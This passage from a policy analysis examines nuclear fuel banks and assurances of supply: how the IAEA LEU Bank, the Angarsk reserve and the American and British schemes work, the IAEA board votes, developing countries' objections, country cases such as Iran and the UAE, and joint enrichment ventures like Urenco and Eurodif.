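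The bank could therefore protect a country with one or two reactors for long enough to find another supplier, but it could do little in a large crisis. The European Union's 19 Soviet-designed reactors have a combined capacity of 11,000 megawatts, and three reloads would meet their fuel needs for just over three months.

### A request from start to finish

Suppose a country with one 1,000-megawatt reactor quarrels with its supplier's government, which blocks the next delivery. Under the IAEA's release rules, the country must show that "exceptional circumstances" have disrupted the supply of LEU to a power plant. It must also be unable to get LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means. The rules do not mention politics, so a war that closed shipping routes might also qualify. A high price presumably would not, because the uranium would still be for sale.

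A country that loses one supplier has to try the others before it can turn to the bank. The bank matters only in the rare case where every supplier refuses a country that has kept to its commitments. John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, said in 2010 that nobody had explained how such a refusal would come about. He added that the country would then be asking the same governments for fuel through the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. His second objection is weaker for the bank in Kazakhstan, because the donors have already paid and the IAEA owns the uranium. His first is harder to answer while several enrichment companies compete for customers.

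The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. In its latest yearly report, the IAEA must have found no diversion of declared material there, and its board must not be considering any safeguards issue that concerns the country. India and Pakistan have power reactors but no comprehensive agreement, so they cannot use the bank.

NTI points out that the country does not need an additional protocol, the agreement that helps inspectors look for undeclared material. A government with a hidden enrichment plant could therefore qualify until inspectors found evidence of it. Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, criticised the draft rules for this kind of gap. He wanted them to also require that the IAEA's staff had found no sign of a possible proliferation concern, but the published rules have no such requirement.

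Goldschmidt also objected that a country did not have to meet any safety or security standards to qualify. The IAEA deals with these in the supply agreement, which applies its safety standards and physical protection measures to the LEU. The buyer therefore promises to meet the standards, but does not have to show that it meets them before it can apply.

The director general decides whether the country qualifies and keeps the board informed, but does not need its approval. According to Yudin's study, Angarsk has the same rule because the board may include the governments that stopped the supply, and they could block the request. Those governments still have some influence over the bank in Kazakhstan, because a country cannot buy from it while the board is considering a safeguards issue about that country. NTI notes that countries the IAEA has criticised, such as Iran, may not regard the director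 general as neutral either.

If the director general agrees, the country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before any uranium leaves. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the price is the market price at the time. Russia's reserve was valued at $250 million in 2010 and $300 million in early 2011, which suggests that one reload would have cost roughly $60 million to $75 million. The bank therefore protects a country against a refusal to sell but not against a rise in price, and a political crisis could easily cause both.

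The supply agreement allows the country to use the LEU only as fuel for a power reactor. Without the IAEA's consent, it may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it to anyone else. The United States demanded similar consent rights from Euratom in 1978, but here an international body holds them. They cover only the uranium from the bank. The country does not have to give up enrichment in general, so it could buy from the bank while building its own enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association (2015) reports that the IAEA's members insisted that the bank leave their treaty rights intact.

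The Ulba plant then prepares the cylinders and sends them by rail to a factory that can make the fuel. The IAEA uses the payment to buy replacement uranium. The original purchase took about a year or more, from the signing of contracts in 2018 to the last delivery in December 2019. If one country bought the whole stock, a second might have to wait about as long.

### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia proposed its own reserve in June 2007 and finished stocking it in late November 2010, before the IAEA's board approved the bank in Kazakhstan. The agreement for the reserve, which Yudin's study reprints, took effect on 29 January 2011. It sets the size at 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, with at least a third at the upper figure. That amount contains about 81 tonnes of uranium. The reserve is at the International Uranium Enrichment Center, a company that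 sells enrichment to its member states, but a country doesn't have to be a member to draw on the reserve.

Russia pays for storage, security and inspections. It needed no new enrichment plant and had spent only about $1 million on the storage building by the end of 2010. This helps explain why it moved faster than the IAEA, which had to raise money, find a host and buy the uranium.

A country applies to the IAEA and has to meet similar safeguards conditions. The country needs only evidence for its claim that is convincing on its face, provided no clear information contradicts it. Once the director general notifies Russia, the Russian government must issue the permits and move the uranium to the port of St Petersburg.

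Russia owns the uranium until it reaches the port. Ownership then passes to the IAEA, which can transfer it to the buyer immediately. The IAEA insisted on this because the owner might be liable for a nuclear accident during the long journey from Siberia. The IAEA pays Russia on the same day, at a price based on recent spot prices. According to the IAEA, the money goes towards refilling the reserve.

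Under its agreement with the IAEA, Russia has no right to choose the buyers, but it holds the uranium, runs the railway and the port, and issues the export licence. If Russia refuses to deliver, the agreement provides only for consultations, whereas a dispute with Kazakhstan can go to arbitrators. Russia can also end the arrangement with a year's notice. The reserve is therefore more useful to a country that Western suppliers have cut off than to one that has quarrelled with Russia.

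Some governments distrusted the plan for a Russian fuel reserve from the start. When the IAEA's board voted on it in November 2009, 23 members supported it, eight opposed it and three abstained. Yudin's study attributes such resistance to a suspicion that fuel assurances would restrict countries' right to enrich uranium, although the Russian reserve does not restrict that right.

### American and British assurances

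The United States proposed a national reserve in September 2005 and announced the American Assured Fuel Supply in 2011, as Exchange Monitor notes. Unlike the Russian reserve, the 2005 proposal would have restricted the buyer's right to develop enrichment. Uranium from an American stock needs an American export licence, so the reserve offers a buyer little protection in a dispute with Washington.

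Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, first proposed in 2007 as "enrichment bonds", backs an ordinary enrichment contract with a government promise instead of a uranium reserve. Any supplier country can use it. The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA sign an agreement in which the supplier's government promises to issue an export licence and not to withdraw it for political reasons. The buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and meet the same kind of safeguards conditions as for the IAEA's bank. If the IAEA's director general can no longer confirm that the buyer meets these conditions, the supplier country suspends the licence. It can then ask for the uranium back, along with any plutonium made from it.

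The promise has a large exception. The supplier may stop exports if its international obligations or its "published export licensing standards" require it, and those standards include its own legislation. The model agreement does not freeze those standards at signing. In 1978 the United States changed the terms of its exports to Euratom by passing a law, and a guarantee with this wording might not have prevented that. Each agreement also lasts no more than three years, while a reactor runs for decades. Britain presented the plan as the backup layer of ElBaradei's scheme, but the plan does not commit any other company to take over the deliveries.

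| | Owner of the uranium | Size | Trigger | Main conditions | Who could block delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | IAEA | 90 tonnes | Exceptional disruption and no other source | Comprehensive safeguards, no open issue, payment in advance | Director general, Kazakhstan, transit countries |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia until St Petersburg, then the IAEA and the buyer | 120 tonnes of hexafluoride | Disruption that is not technical or commercial | Similar safeguards conditions, payment on delivery | Director general, Russia |
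| American Assured Fuel Supply | United States | A national reserve of LEU | A decision by the American government | American export law | United States |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | The parties to the supply contract | No stock | None: it covers a contract from the start | Treaty membership and safeguards conditions | Supplier's government, or the director general by not confirming the conditions |

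### From the warehouse to the reactor

A country that has met every condition and paid still has to get the uranium out of Kazakhstan. The host agreement requires the IAEA to give the Kazakh government at least 90 days' notice of any planned export. The French delivery in 2019 took more than four weeks by lorry, ship and train, and a shipment in the other direction would probably take about as long. The uranium would therefore take about four months to reach a fuel factory. A utility that keeps a spare reload, as every utility in the European Union did at the end of 2025, could manage this delay, but one that waits until its store is empty could not.

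Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and the IAEA has arranged transit through two of its neighbours, Russia and China. Under an agreement signed in June 2015, Russia must ensure that the uranium crosses its territory safely. Rosatom is responsible for this, and its subsidiary Tenex handles the transport, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. If Rosatom stopped supplying a customer with fuel and the customer turned to the bank, the IAEA might have to ask Rosatom to carry the replacement. The IAEA could ship through China instead, but neither of the 2019 deliveries went that way.

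The larger problem is that no reactor can burn uranium hexafluoride. A factory has to convert it into oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, seal the pellets in metal rods and assemble the rods in the pattern the reactor needs. The IAEA had a good reason to store hexafluoride instead of finished assemblies. According to another NTI page, hexafluoride can become fuel for many commercial designs, whereas an assembly fits only one. A bank of assemblies would need a separate stock for each type of reactor.

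But a country that normally buys finished fuel from the company that cut it off would still need another company to make the bank's uranium into fuel. If the only other fuel maker is abroad, that company's government must allow the export of the finished assemblies, and the IAEA must agree to the transfer. If the company has never made fuel for the reactor, the new fuel must also go through the long approval process that slowed Europe's switch from Russian fuel. The British proposal mentions a similar guarantee for fuel manufacturing, but only as a future possibility.

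## Have fuel banks persuaded any country not to enrich?

Neither the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan nor Russia's reserve at Angarsk has made a publicly known sale, and no country is known to have given up enrichment because of them. When the IAEA's board debated the two plans in 2009 and 2010, developing countries insisted that a bank must not take away their right to enrich, and the board agreed. A bank can therefore influence only a government that wants enrichment mainly to secure its fuel. The choices of the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Brazil and Saudi Arabia suggest that other motives usually matter more.

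### A reserve nobody has used

In August 2024 the Ulba plant, which stores the IAEA's uranium, said that nobody had asked for any since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The stock still seemed to be complete in January 2026, when Kazakhstanskaya Pravda described 60 containers holding 90 tonnes. Specialists checked 24 of them for leaks in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024, using ultrasound so that they didn't have to empty each one for a pressure test. No country had signed an agreement to use the Angarsk reserve by March 2010, according to NTI, and no later purchase is publicly known.

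The absence of requests is hard to interpret. The IAEA's secretariat described its bank as "designed to be used rarely", and like insurance, it can be useful in years when nobody draws on it. But the bank was also supposed to change decisions about enrichment, and this record doesn't show whether it did. Nobody would have drawn on the bank whether it had reassured several governments or no government had ever taken it into account.

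The market may also have made the bank unnecessary. In its 2009 resolution on Angarsk, the board noted that a well-functioning market already assured supply. The most serious scare since then came in 2022, when European operators of Soviet-designed reactors feared that Russia would cut off their fuel. The bank could not have helped much, because deliveries continued and the operators needed finished fuel assemblies.

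Even Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's fuel bank, plans a national uranium reserve for its exclusive use as it prepares to build nuclear power stations, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026). It would leave some deposits unmined, set aside part of its uranium output and keep fuel assemblies at each power station. It may also stockpile LEU. A country can do all of this to secure its fuel supply without enriching uranium or relying on the IAEA.

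### How the board voted

In June 2009 the board considered the Russian reserve, the IAEA-owned bank and a German plan for a multinational enrichment plant, and approved none of them. The board normally decides by consensus, but Russia asked for a vote on its plan in November, as Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The IAEA's bank went to a vote a year later.

| | Angarsk reserve, 27 November 2009 | IAEA bank, 3 December 2010 |
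|---|---|---|
| For | 23 | 28 |
| Against | 8 | 0 |
| Abstained | 3 | 6 |
| Absent | 1 | 1 |

Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against the Angarsk fuel bank. Half of them (Argentina, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa) had enriched uranium themselves, so they had both a principle and their own technology to defend.

Horner's country-by-country list in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* shows that none of the eight countries that opposed Angarsk voted for the IAEA's bank, so the second result does not reflect a change of heart among them. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and the other three had left the board. Three of the five extra votes came from India and Kenya, which had abstained on Angarsk, and Azerbaijan, which had missed that vote but supported the plan. The other two came from changes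 in the board's membership. A European diplomat told Horner that the new board was more favourable and that the United States had lobbied hard.

### What developing countries objected to

The Group of 77 (G77), an alliance of developing countries in the United Nations system, set out its case in the *Statement of the G-77 and China during the IAEA Board of Governors* (2009). China was associated with the statement but voted for both reserves.

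The group's main concern was the right to enrich. It argued that fear of proliferation must not restrict any country's peaceful nuclear work, and that no fuel scheme should discourage countries from developing enrichment. It also objected to calling a technology too "sensitive" to spread. The secretariat replied that the board had already classed enrichment and reprocessing as sensitive when it set conditions for technical help. Corey Hinderstein of NTI made a better argument, which did not depend on accusing anyone. She said that a government might build an enrichment plant in good faith, but a later government could misuse it or pass on the technology.

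The dispute was also about status. The Non-Proliferation Treaty already divides its members into two classes, and many governments feared that fuel banks would add another division, between countries that sell enriched uranium and countries that depend on them. India's explanation of its vote for the IAEA's bank supports that reading, because India said it would like to take part "as a supplier state" even though it could not buy from the bank.

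Some of the objections were more practical:

- Many reactors run on natural uranium, which neither reserve would hold. The G77 thought this omission made it look as though the real aim was to discourage enrichment. An Argentine diplomat read the statement, and Argentina has reactors of this kind.
- A supplier that stopped deliveries for political reasons could claim that the problem was commercial or technical, and so prevent the buyer from using a reserve meant only for political disruptions.
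- A country would lose access while the board was considering a safeguards report about it. Such reports sometimes rested on allegations, or asked a government to do more than the law required.
- The reserves did not cover the making of fuel assemblies, whose designs usually belong to the reactor's manufacturer.

Under the final plan for the IAEA's bank, a buyer does not have to prove that a disruption had a political cause, which dealt with the problem of false excuses. The Angarsk rules still exclude technical and commercial disruptions. Neither plan solved the problems of natural uranium or fuel manufacture, and both kept the rule on open safeguards issues.

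On the day of the second vote, G77 (2010) added that donors should have no influence over decisions and that private contributions needed close consultation with all members. The concern was reasonable, since NTI and the American government had together promised about two thirds of the $150 million. The group also asked who would compensate a buyer whose delivery was delayed, and what would happen if the donations ran out.

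Supporters answered that no single country would own the bank. Power Technology made the same argument and added that the bank therefore could not serve as a political weapon. The argument is fairly strong for the uranium in Kazakhstan and much weaker for Angarsk, where Russia controls delivery. In a 2010 United Nations study, Yudin concluded that distrust among governments was the central obstacle and that the legal and technical questions could all be solved in time.

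### What the board conceded

Some early proposals would have required countries to renounce enrichment before they could use a bank. Many of the intended customers objected, and under the plan that the board approved in 2010, receiving uranium from the bank "shall not require giving up the right" to develop a national fuel industry. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, told reporters after the vote that the bank would protect every country's right to peaceful nuclear energy, according to Kyodo News' *IAEA agrees on establishment of int'l nuclear fuel bank* (2010).

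This may seem to have defeated the bank's purpose, since a government can now rely on the bank and still build its own enrichment plant. The former senator Sam Nunn, NTI's co-chairman, welcomed the vote because the bank would give countries an alternative to enrichment. An American official told Horner that non-proliferation was Washington's main reason for supporting the bank, while some other governments saw it as an insurance policy.

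The concession probably made little difference, however. A government that wanted its own plant could have refused the condition and stayed out of the bank, giving up only the chance to buy about three reloads for one large reactor at full price. With the condition attached, such a small benefit would mostly have attracted countries that had no plans to enrich.

By a rough calculation, the bank is worth little in money to a country with one large reactor. The reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, which would cost $22 million at an assumed price of $150 per SWU. If the country built a plant that enriched at three times the market rate, as in Wood and colleagues' example, it would pay an extra $44 million a year for independence. One reload cost roughly $60 million to $75 million at 2010 and 2011 prices. If the country bought and stored three reloads itself, the interest at 5% would be $9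 million to $11 million a year, plus the cost of storage.

A national stock therefore costs about a quarter of the extra expense of a national plant, and would give the country about three years to find a new supplier. The IAEA's bank, which the country has to share with others, saves it at most the cost of that stock. If fuel security were the only motive, few countries with one or two reactors would build an enrichment plant even without a bank. A country with twenty reactors might, because it would need a much larger stock and could run a plant more cheaply.

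The bank may still matter in diplomacy. The former American energy secretary Ernest Moniz argues that it makes it awkward for governments to explain why they would pay so much for an enrichment plant when they can get fuel from the bank, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in May 2026. A government can reply that the bank is small and excludes countries under investigation. Still, the bank makes it somewhat harder to present enrichment as the only way to secure a country's electricity supply.

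ElBaradei, who had promoted a fuel bank as head of the IAEA, did not expect it to be enough. In June 2009 he told the agency's board that countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants could make nuclear weapons within months, and that all enrichment and reprocessing should eventually be under multinational control. He called the bank only a first step towards this, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

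### The Emirates gave up enrichment for a wider deal

The United Arab Emirates announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and made this binding in a nuclear cooperation agreement that it signed with the United States in May 2009. The IAEA's board had not yet approved either reserve, so the government cannot have relied on fuel from them when it made its decision. The prospect of a bank may still have helped it to defend that decision at home. The Emirates had pledged money to the IAEA's bank by March 2009, and later sponsored the resolution that created it.

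The United Arab Emirates secured its fuel through commercial contracts, signed in 2012 with six companies for uranium, conversion and enrichment, so that no single supplier could stop its reactors. It had no enrichment industry to protect and depended on the United States for its defence. By giving up enrichment, it gained the American cooperation and foreign confidence in its plans that it needed to build four large reactors quickly. Finished power stations also offered considerable prestige, which the government wanted.

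The Emirates can ask to renegotiate its promise not to enrich if another country in the Middle East without nuclear weapons gets better terms from the United States. Its decision therefore depends partly on what its neighbours are allowed, which a fuel bank does not change.

### Iran had fuel for its reactor and enriched anyway

According to Iran Times, the IAEA created its bank partly because Iran complained about unreliable suppliers. The complaints had some basis, since Western companies and governments had abandoned nuclear contracts with Iran after the 1979 revolution, and Iran received no uranium from the French-led enrichment company in which it held a share. But in 2005 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and to take back the spent fuel. Iran began enriching at its Natanz plant the following year.

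A single supplier cannot fully guarantee fuel, particularly when it can use deliveries as leverage, so Iran could claim that it needed a backup. But its enrichment plants were poorly suited to providing one. Even before the American strikes of June 2025, they could probably supply at most about two thirds of the enrichment that one large reactor needs. Iran would also have needed the design and approvals to turn the enriched uranium into fuel for a Russian reactor. Fuel security cannot explain Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% either, because that is far above reactor grade.

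That stock is much easier to explain as a way to keep a weapons option or gain bargaining power. National pride also played a part, since Iranian governments have long presented enrichment as a scientific achievement and a right that foreigners want to deny Iran. The IAEA's bank satisfied none of these motives. Iran also could not buy from it while the agency's board was examining Iran's safeguards record. After the vote, Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said that Iran would accept the bank if it had a branch in Iran, which would have put some of the uranium within the government's reach.

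Others have since suggested that Iran could send uranium to Kazakhstan instead of buying it there. When the IAEA signed the agreement for Kazakhstan to host the bank, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, said Iran might offer some of its LEU for the bank's stock, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan to host IAEA nuclear fuel bank to assist non-proliferation* (2015). In May 2026 Kazakhstan offered to take Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, Al Bayan reported, citing the Financial Times. The bank is not licensed for that material, so the plan would need a separate legal agreement and a new facility. Senior Iranian sources said that month that Tehran had not agreed to hand the material over. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* describes the fate of Iran's stockpile as a question for American and Iranian negotiators.

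### Brazil kept an industry and Saudi Arabia an option

Brazil's navy developed centrifuges under a secret programme, and the country announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium. The IAEA's bank opened more than thirty years later, so it could only have persuaded Brazil to close a working industry. The navy also wants fuel for a nuclear-powered submarine, and the bank could not supply that fuel.

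Brazil publicly justified enrichment partly as a way to secure its fuel supply, but it was not always short of fuel. In the 1990s its state fuel company, INB, lent a Swiss trader enriched uranium that had been in storage since 1984. Industry, naval ambitions and national independence better explain the enrichment plant that INB now runs at Resende. The plant does not prove that Brazil wants a bomb, because the country's constitution has restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes since 1988, and Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear material.

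Saudi Arabia has no nuclear power stations, so it has no fuel supply that anyone could interrupt. In January 2025 its energy minister said that the kingdom would enrich uranium and sell it. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had given a military reason for keeping that option, saying that Saudi Arabia would quickly develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did. When the American and Saudi governments announced in November 2025 that they had finished negotiating on nuclear cooperation, the announcement included no Saudi promise to forgo enrichment. A fuel bank could protect future Saudi power stations against a cut in supply, but it would not give the kingdom an export business or an answer to an Iranian bomb.

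### Why statistics cannot settle the question

Few countries ever start enriching, so the effect of two reserves that nobody has used would be hard to measure statistically. Suppose that before the IAEA's bank opened, one new country had started enriching every five years on average. If the bank had no effect, there would still be about a 25% chance that no new country would start in the seven years after it opened. If the bank halved the rate, the chance would be about 50%. Seven years without a new country enriching would therefore be only weak evidence that the bank worked.

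The closest research concerns civil nuclear trade in general. In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries which received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. But governments that already wanted weapons may have sought more civil help, which could explain part of the relationship.

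*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is more reassuring. It found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. Power programmes give a country skills that are useful for building weapons, but they also attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging.

The disagreement matters because, according to Power Technology, Amano hoped the bank would give more countries the confidence to adopt nuclear power. Fuhrmann's findings suggest that this could slightly increase the risk of proliferation. Miller's argument suggests that it might not, as long as the newcomers keep buying their fuel abroad and would lose it if they broke the rules. The IAEA's bank preserves this pressure to comply by excluding countries with open safeguards issues, while a national enrichment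 plant would weaken the pressure.

### The government a bank could sway

A fuel bank is most likely to persuade a country that is building its first reactor, has no centrifuge industry and faces no threat that makes it want a weapons option. The country would also have to distrust its main supplier but trust the IAEA. An American official told Horner that the intended customers were countries whose programmes were "just starting out". The bank could help such a government decide against enrichment, particularly if ministers needed to show a sceptical public that foreign companies could not switch off the country's power stations.

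These countries were also the least likely to enrich, and they can get most of the same protection by buying from several suppliers and keeping a spare reload of fuel. The bank is much less useful to a government like Iran's, which has more reason to fear losing its fuel supply but also wants to keep the option of building weapons. Its disputes over safeguards would exclude it from the bank, and relaxing the rules to admit it would mean supplying uranium to the countries that the bank's founders most wanted to restrain.

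## Did jointly owned enrichment plants work better than a reserve?

Jointly owned enrichment plants have fuelled reactors for decades, while the reserves in Kazakhstan and at Angarsk are not known to have sold any uranium. In a joint venture, several countries pay for a plant, buy its output and have some say in how it is run. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands also share the enrichment technology in their company, Urenco, whereas the foreign investors in the French plant Eurodif did not get access to its technology. Each design had one serious failure. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch partner to Pakistan, and Iran helped pay for Eurodif but never received any uranium from it.

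A share in a plant gives a country a claim on future production. Euratom's title gives the Community no such claim, and a fuel bank has to buy new uranium once it has sold its stock. A jointly owned plant can also supply much more than a fuel bank holds. In the mid-2000s Eurodif provided about 8 million SWU of enrichment, enough for roughly 55 large reactors for a year. Iran had paid for a 10% share, and a tenth of that output is nearly twice the enrichment used to make the three reloads in the IAEA's bank.

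| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1970 | 1973 | 2007 |
| Original location of the plants | Britain and the Netherlands | France | Russia |
| Who has the technology | All three partners | France | Russia |
| Who can block an export | Any of the three governments | France | Russia |

### Three governments and one centrifuge

In March 1969 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed that each would build a pilot plant. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign network, the German one was built in the Netherlands "for political reasons". A plant on German soil would probably have alarmed neighbours such as France, which had tried during the Euratom talks to prevent an independent German nuclear industry.

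The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. Under its text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), each country has the right to an equal share in the joint companies, and none may exploit the centrifuge commercially on its own. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, which have four months to accept.

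A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the companies. It must agree unanimously before technical information, licences, equipment or enriched uranium can leave the three countries. It also approves the sites of major plants and can give the companies binding instructions.

The partners' access to fuel is unusually secure. The companies must try to fill every enrichment order from customers in the three countries, even if this requires new capacity. If the companies and the other governments will not pay for all of that capacity, the customer's government can provide the rest, and the companies must then fill the order.

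The governments also promised that the technology and material would not help any country without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and the Netherlands, to acquire them. The companies are not allowed to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, so Britain cannot use them to supply its own arsenal. Read literally, the ban does not cover highly enriched uranium for other purposes, such as submarine fuel.

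After ten years, any partner could leave by giving a year's notice. The safeguards and secrecy rules would stay in force until the governments agreed on replacements, but the departing country would still know how to build centrifuges.

### The designs that reached Pakistan

The Joint Committee could veto a technology transfer only if someone asked for its approval, which Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, did not do. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland, the Dutch partner in Urenco. He helped translate German technical documents, so he saw German designs as well as Dutch ones. In December 1975 he returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. He later led the enrichment programme that produced uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

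In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch research centre on nuclear energy, discusses the network alongside his history of Urenco.

Joint development made the leak worse, because it brought German designs within reach of Khan, who worked for a contractor in the Netherlands. But a purely Dutch programme would have needed contractors too, and Khan could have stolen the Dutch designs from one of them, so his case does not show that a national plant would have been safe.

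Nuclear safeguards were not designed to catch thefts like Khan's copying of Urenco's designs. Inspectors look for missing uranium, and Urenco lost none. Urenco could not recover the designs as an owner might recover stolen material, because Pakistan could keep using the knowledge even if it returned every document.

### Iran's stake in a French plant

France founded Eurodif with other European countries in 1973. The partners financed a plant in France and bought their enrichment from it, while the French ran it under French law. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, this arrangement minimised the risk that technology or material would be diverted. But it left the foreign partners less able to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in newer technology.

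Eurodif had no known theft comparable to Khan's. Its use of gaseous diffusion probably helped, because a diffusion plant built from stolen designs would have been much harder to hide than one built from Khan's designs.

Iran joined Eurodif when France badly needed oil. *Oil for Atoms* (2022) recounts that the shah offered in January 1974 to trade petroleum for nuclear reactors. That year he lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build Eurodif, in return for the right to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1975 Iran took over a shareholding that Sweden had given up. Iran held it through Sofidif, which owned a quarter of Eurodif and was itself 40% Iranian and 60% French, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. Iran also took 20% of Coredif, a company set up to study the need for a second plant. In 1977 it paid Eurodif another $180 million for future enrichment.

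Eurodif began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first, and the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. It then demanded the $1 billion back with interest. France replied that Iran owed it more than the $180 million already paid, because the shah had ordered enrichment that Iran no longer wanted.

The French companies sued for damages and sought to freeze the loan repayments owed to Iran, according to the case report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (Cambridge University Press, online 2021). When the French and Iranian governments initialled an agreement on the loan in 1986, French officials hoped that Iran would help free French hostages in Lebanon, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hope for hostages in settlement of Iranian loan*.

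A final settlement was almost ready in July 1991 when Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, asked for enriched uranium as well. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, citing French newspapers, reported that the request had prevented the signing. France refused to deliver the uranium. It said the enrichment contract had expired in 1990, and by then Iran was under Western sanctions.

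At the end of 1991 the two sides reached a settlement that gave Iran no uranium. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so this was worth less than the shah had lent. Iran kept its shares in Sofidif, but it had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, according to a French-language text reposted on the website Akhbarboom. Sofidif could only take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends.

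Iran cites France's refusal as proof that it cannot rely on foreign fuel. France has the better argument about the contract, since Iran had cancelled it and stopped paying twelve years before it asked for uranium. But Iran has a point about the value of its shares, which did not entitle it to any of the plant's output. The European partners got their enrichment, and Eurodif grew to supply almost 100 reactors worldwide. The arrangement worked for countries that stayed on good terms with France. Iran later enriched uranium at home, using centrifuges descended from the designs Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

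### Shares in a Siberian company

President Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres in January 2006. Russia and Kazakhstan set up the first, the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in May 2007. Armenia and Ukraine joined later. The founding companies were Russia's Tekhsnabeksport and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, according to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* says the centre was meant to give members access to enrichment without restricting their own nuclear programmes.

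As in Eurodif, foreign shareholders in the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk do not learn the technology. The centre was also less of a jointly owned plant than Eurodif, because it had no enrichment capacity at first and had to order from the existing Russian plant. PIR Center's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (2022) describes a plan for that plant to give the centre enrichment capacity in exchange for shares. The shareholders might later have paid for new centrifuge cascades, but Russia would have kept the know-how.

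The centre attracted few countries. In August 2007 only three former Soviet republics, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia, were interested, and Iran had shown little interest, according to Oneindia's *Russia touts Siberian uranium enrichment centre* (2007). Ukraine's membership shows the risk of such an arrangement, since a share in a Russian company can hardly have reassured Ukraine about its fuel after Russia invaded in 2022.

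Kazakhstan had a larger stake in Russian enrichment through a separate venture, which relied on a plant in the Urals. In 2020 Kazatomprom sold its half of the venture, except for one share, to its Russian partner for about $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) explains that the remaining share let Kazatomprom keep working with Rosatom, and that both countries stayed active in the Angarsk centre. Kazakhstan evidently did not think it needed to own half of such a venture to have access to enrichment.

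### The 2005 expert group

In June 2004, ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, asked a group of experts how countries could share control of enrichment, reprocessing and spent fuel. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of IAEA safeguards, chaired the group, which met over seven months. Its members came from 26 countries but took part in a personal capacity, so their advice did not commit their governments. The IAEA published their report as *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (INFCIRC/640, 2005).

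The experts set out five approaches. The first was to strengthen the existing market through long-term contracts and more transparent arrangements with suppliers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The second was supply guarantees involving the IAEA, which could include a fuel bank. The other three were turning national plants into multinational ones, building new jointly owned plants and, if nuclear power expanded greatly, organising much of the fuel cycle by region.

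Their aim was to reduce the risk of proliferation while "preserving assurances of supply and services around the world". The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle* quotes this phrase and describes a voluntary bargain in which countries that chose not to develop their own plants would receive extra assurances of supply. Governments mostly pursued the less ambitious approaches, creating the two reserves but not the multinational plant Germany had proposed.

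### A consortium for Iran

Around the time of the expert group, Russia proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and join a venture in Russia. Iran's response was mixed, and Arms Control Today suggested that Iran's experience with Eurodif might explain its reluctance.

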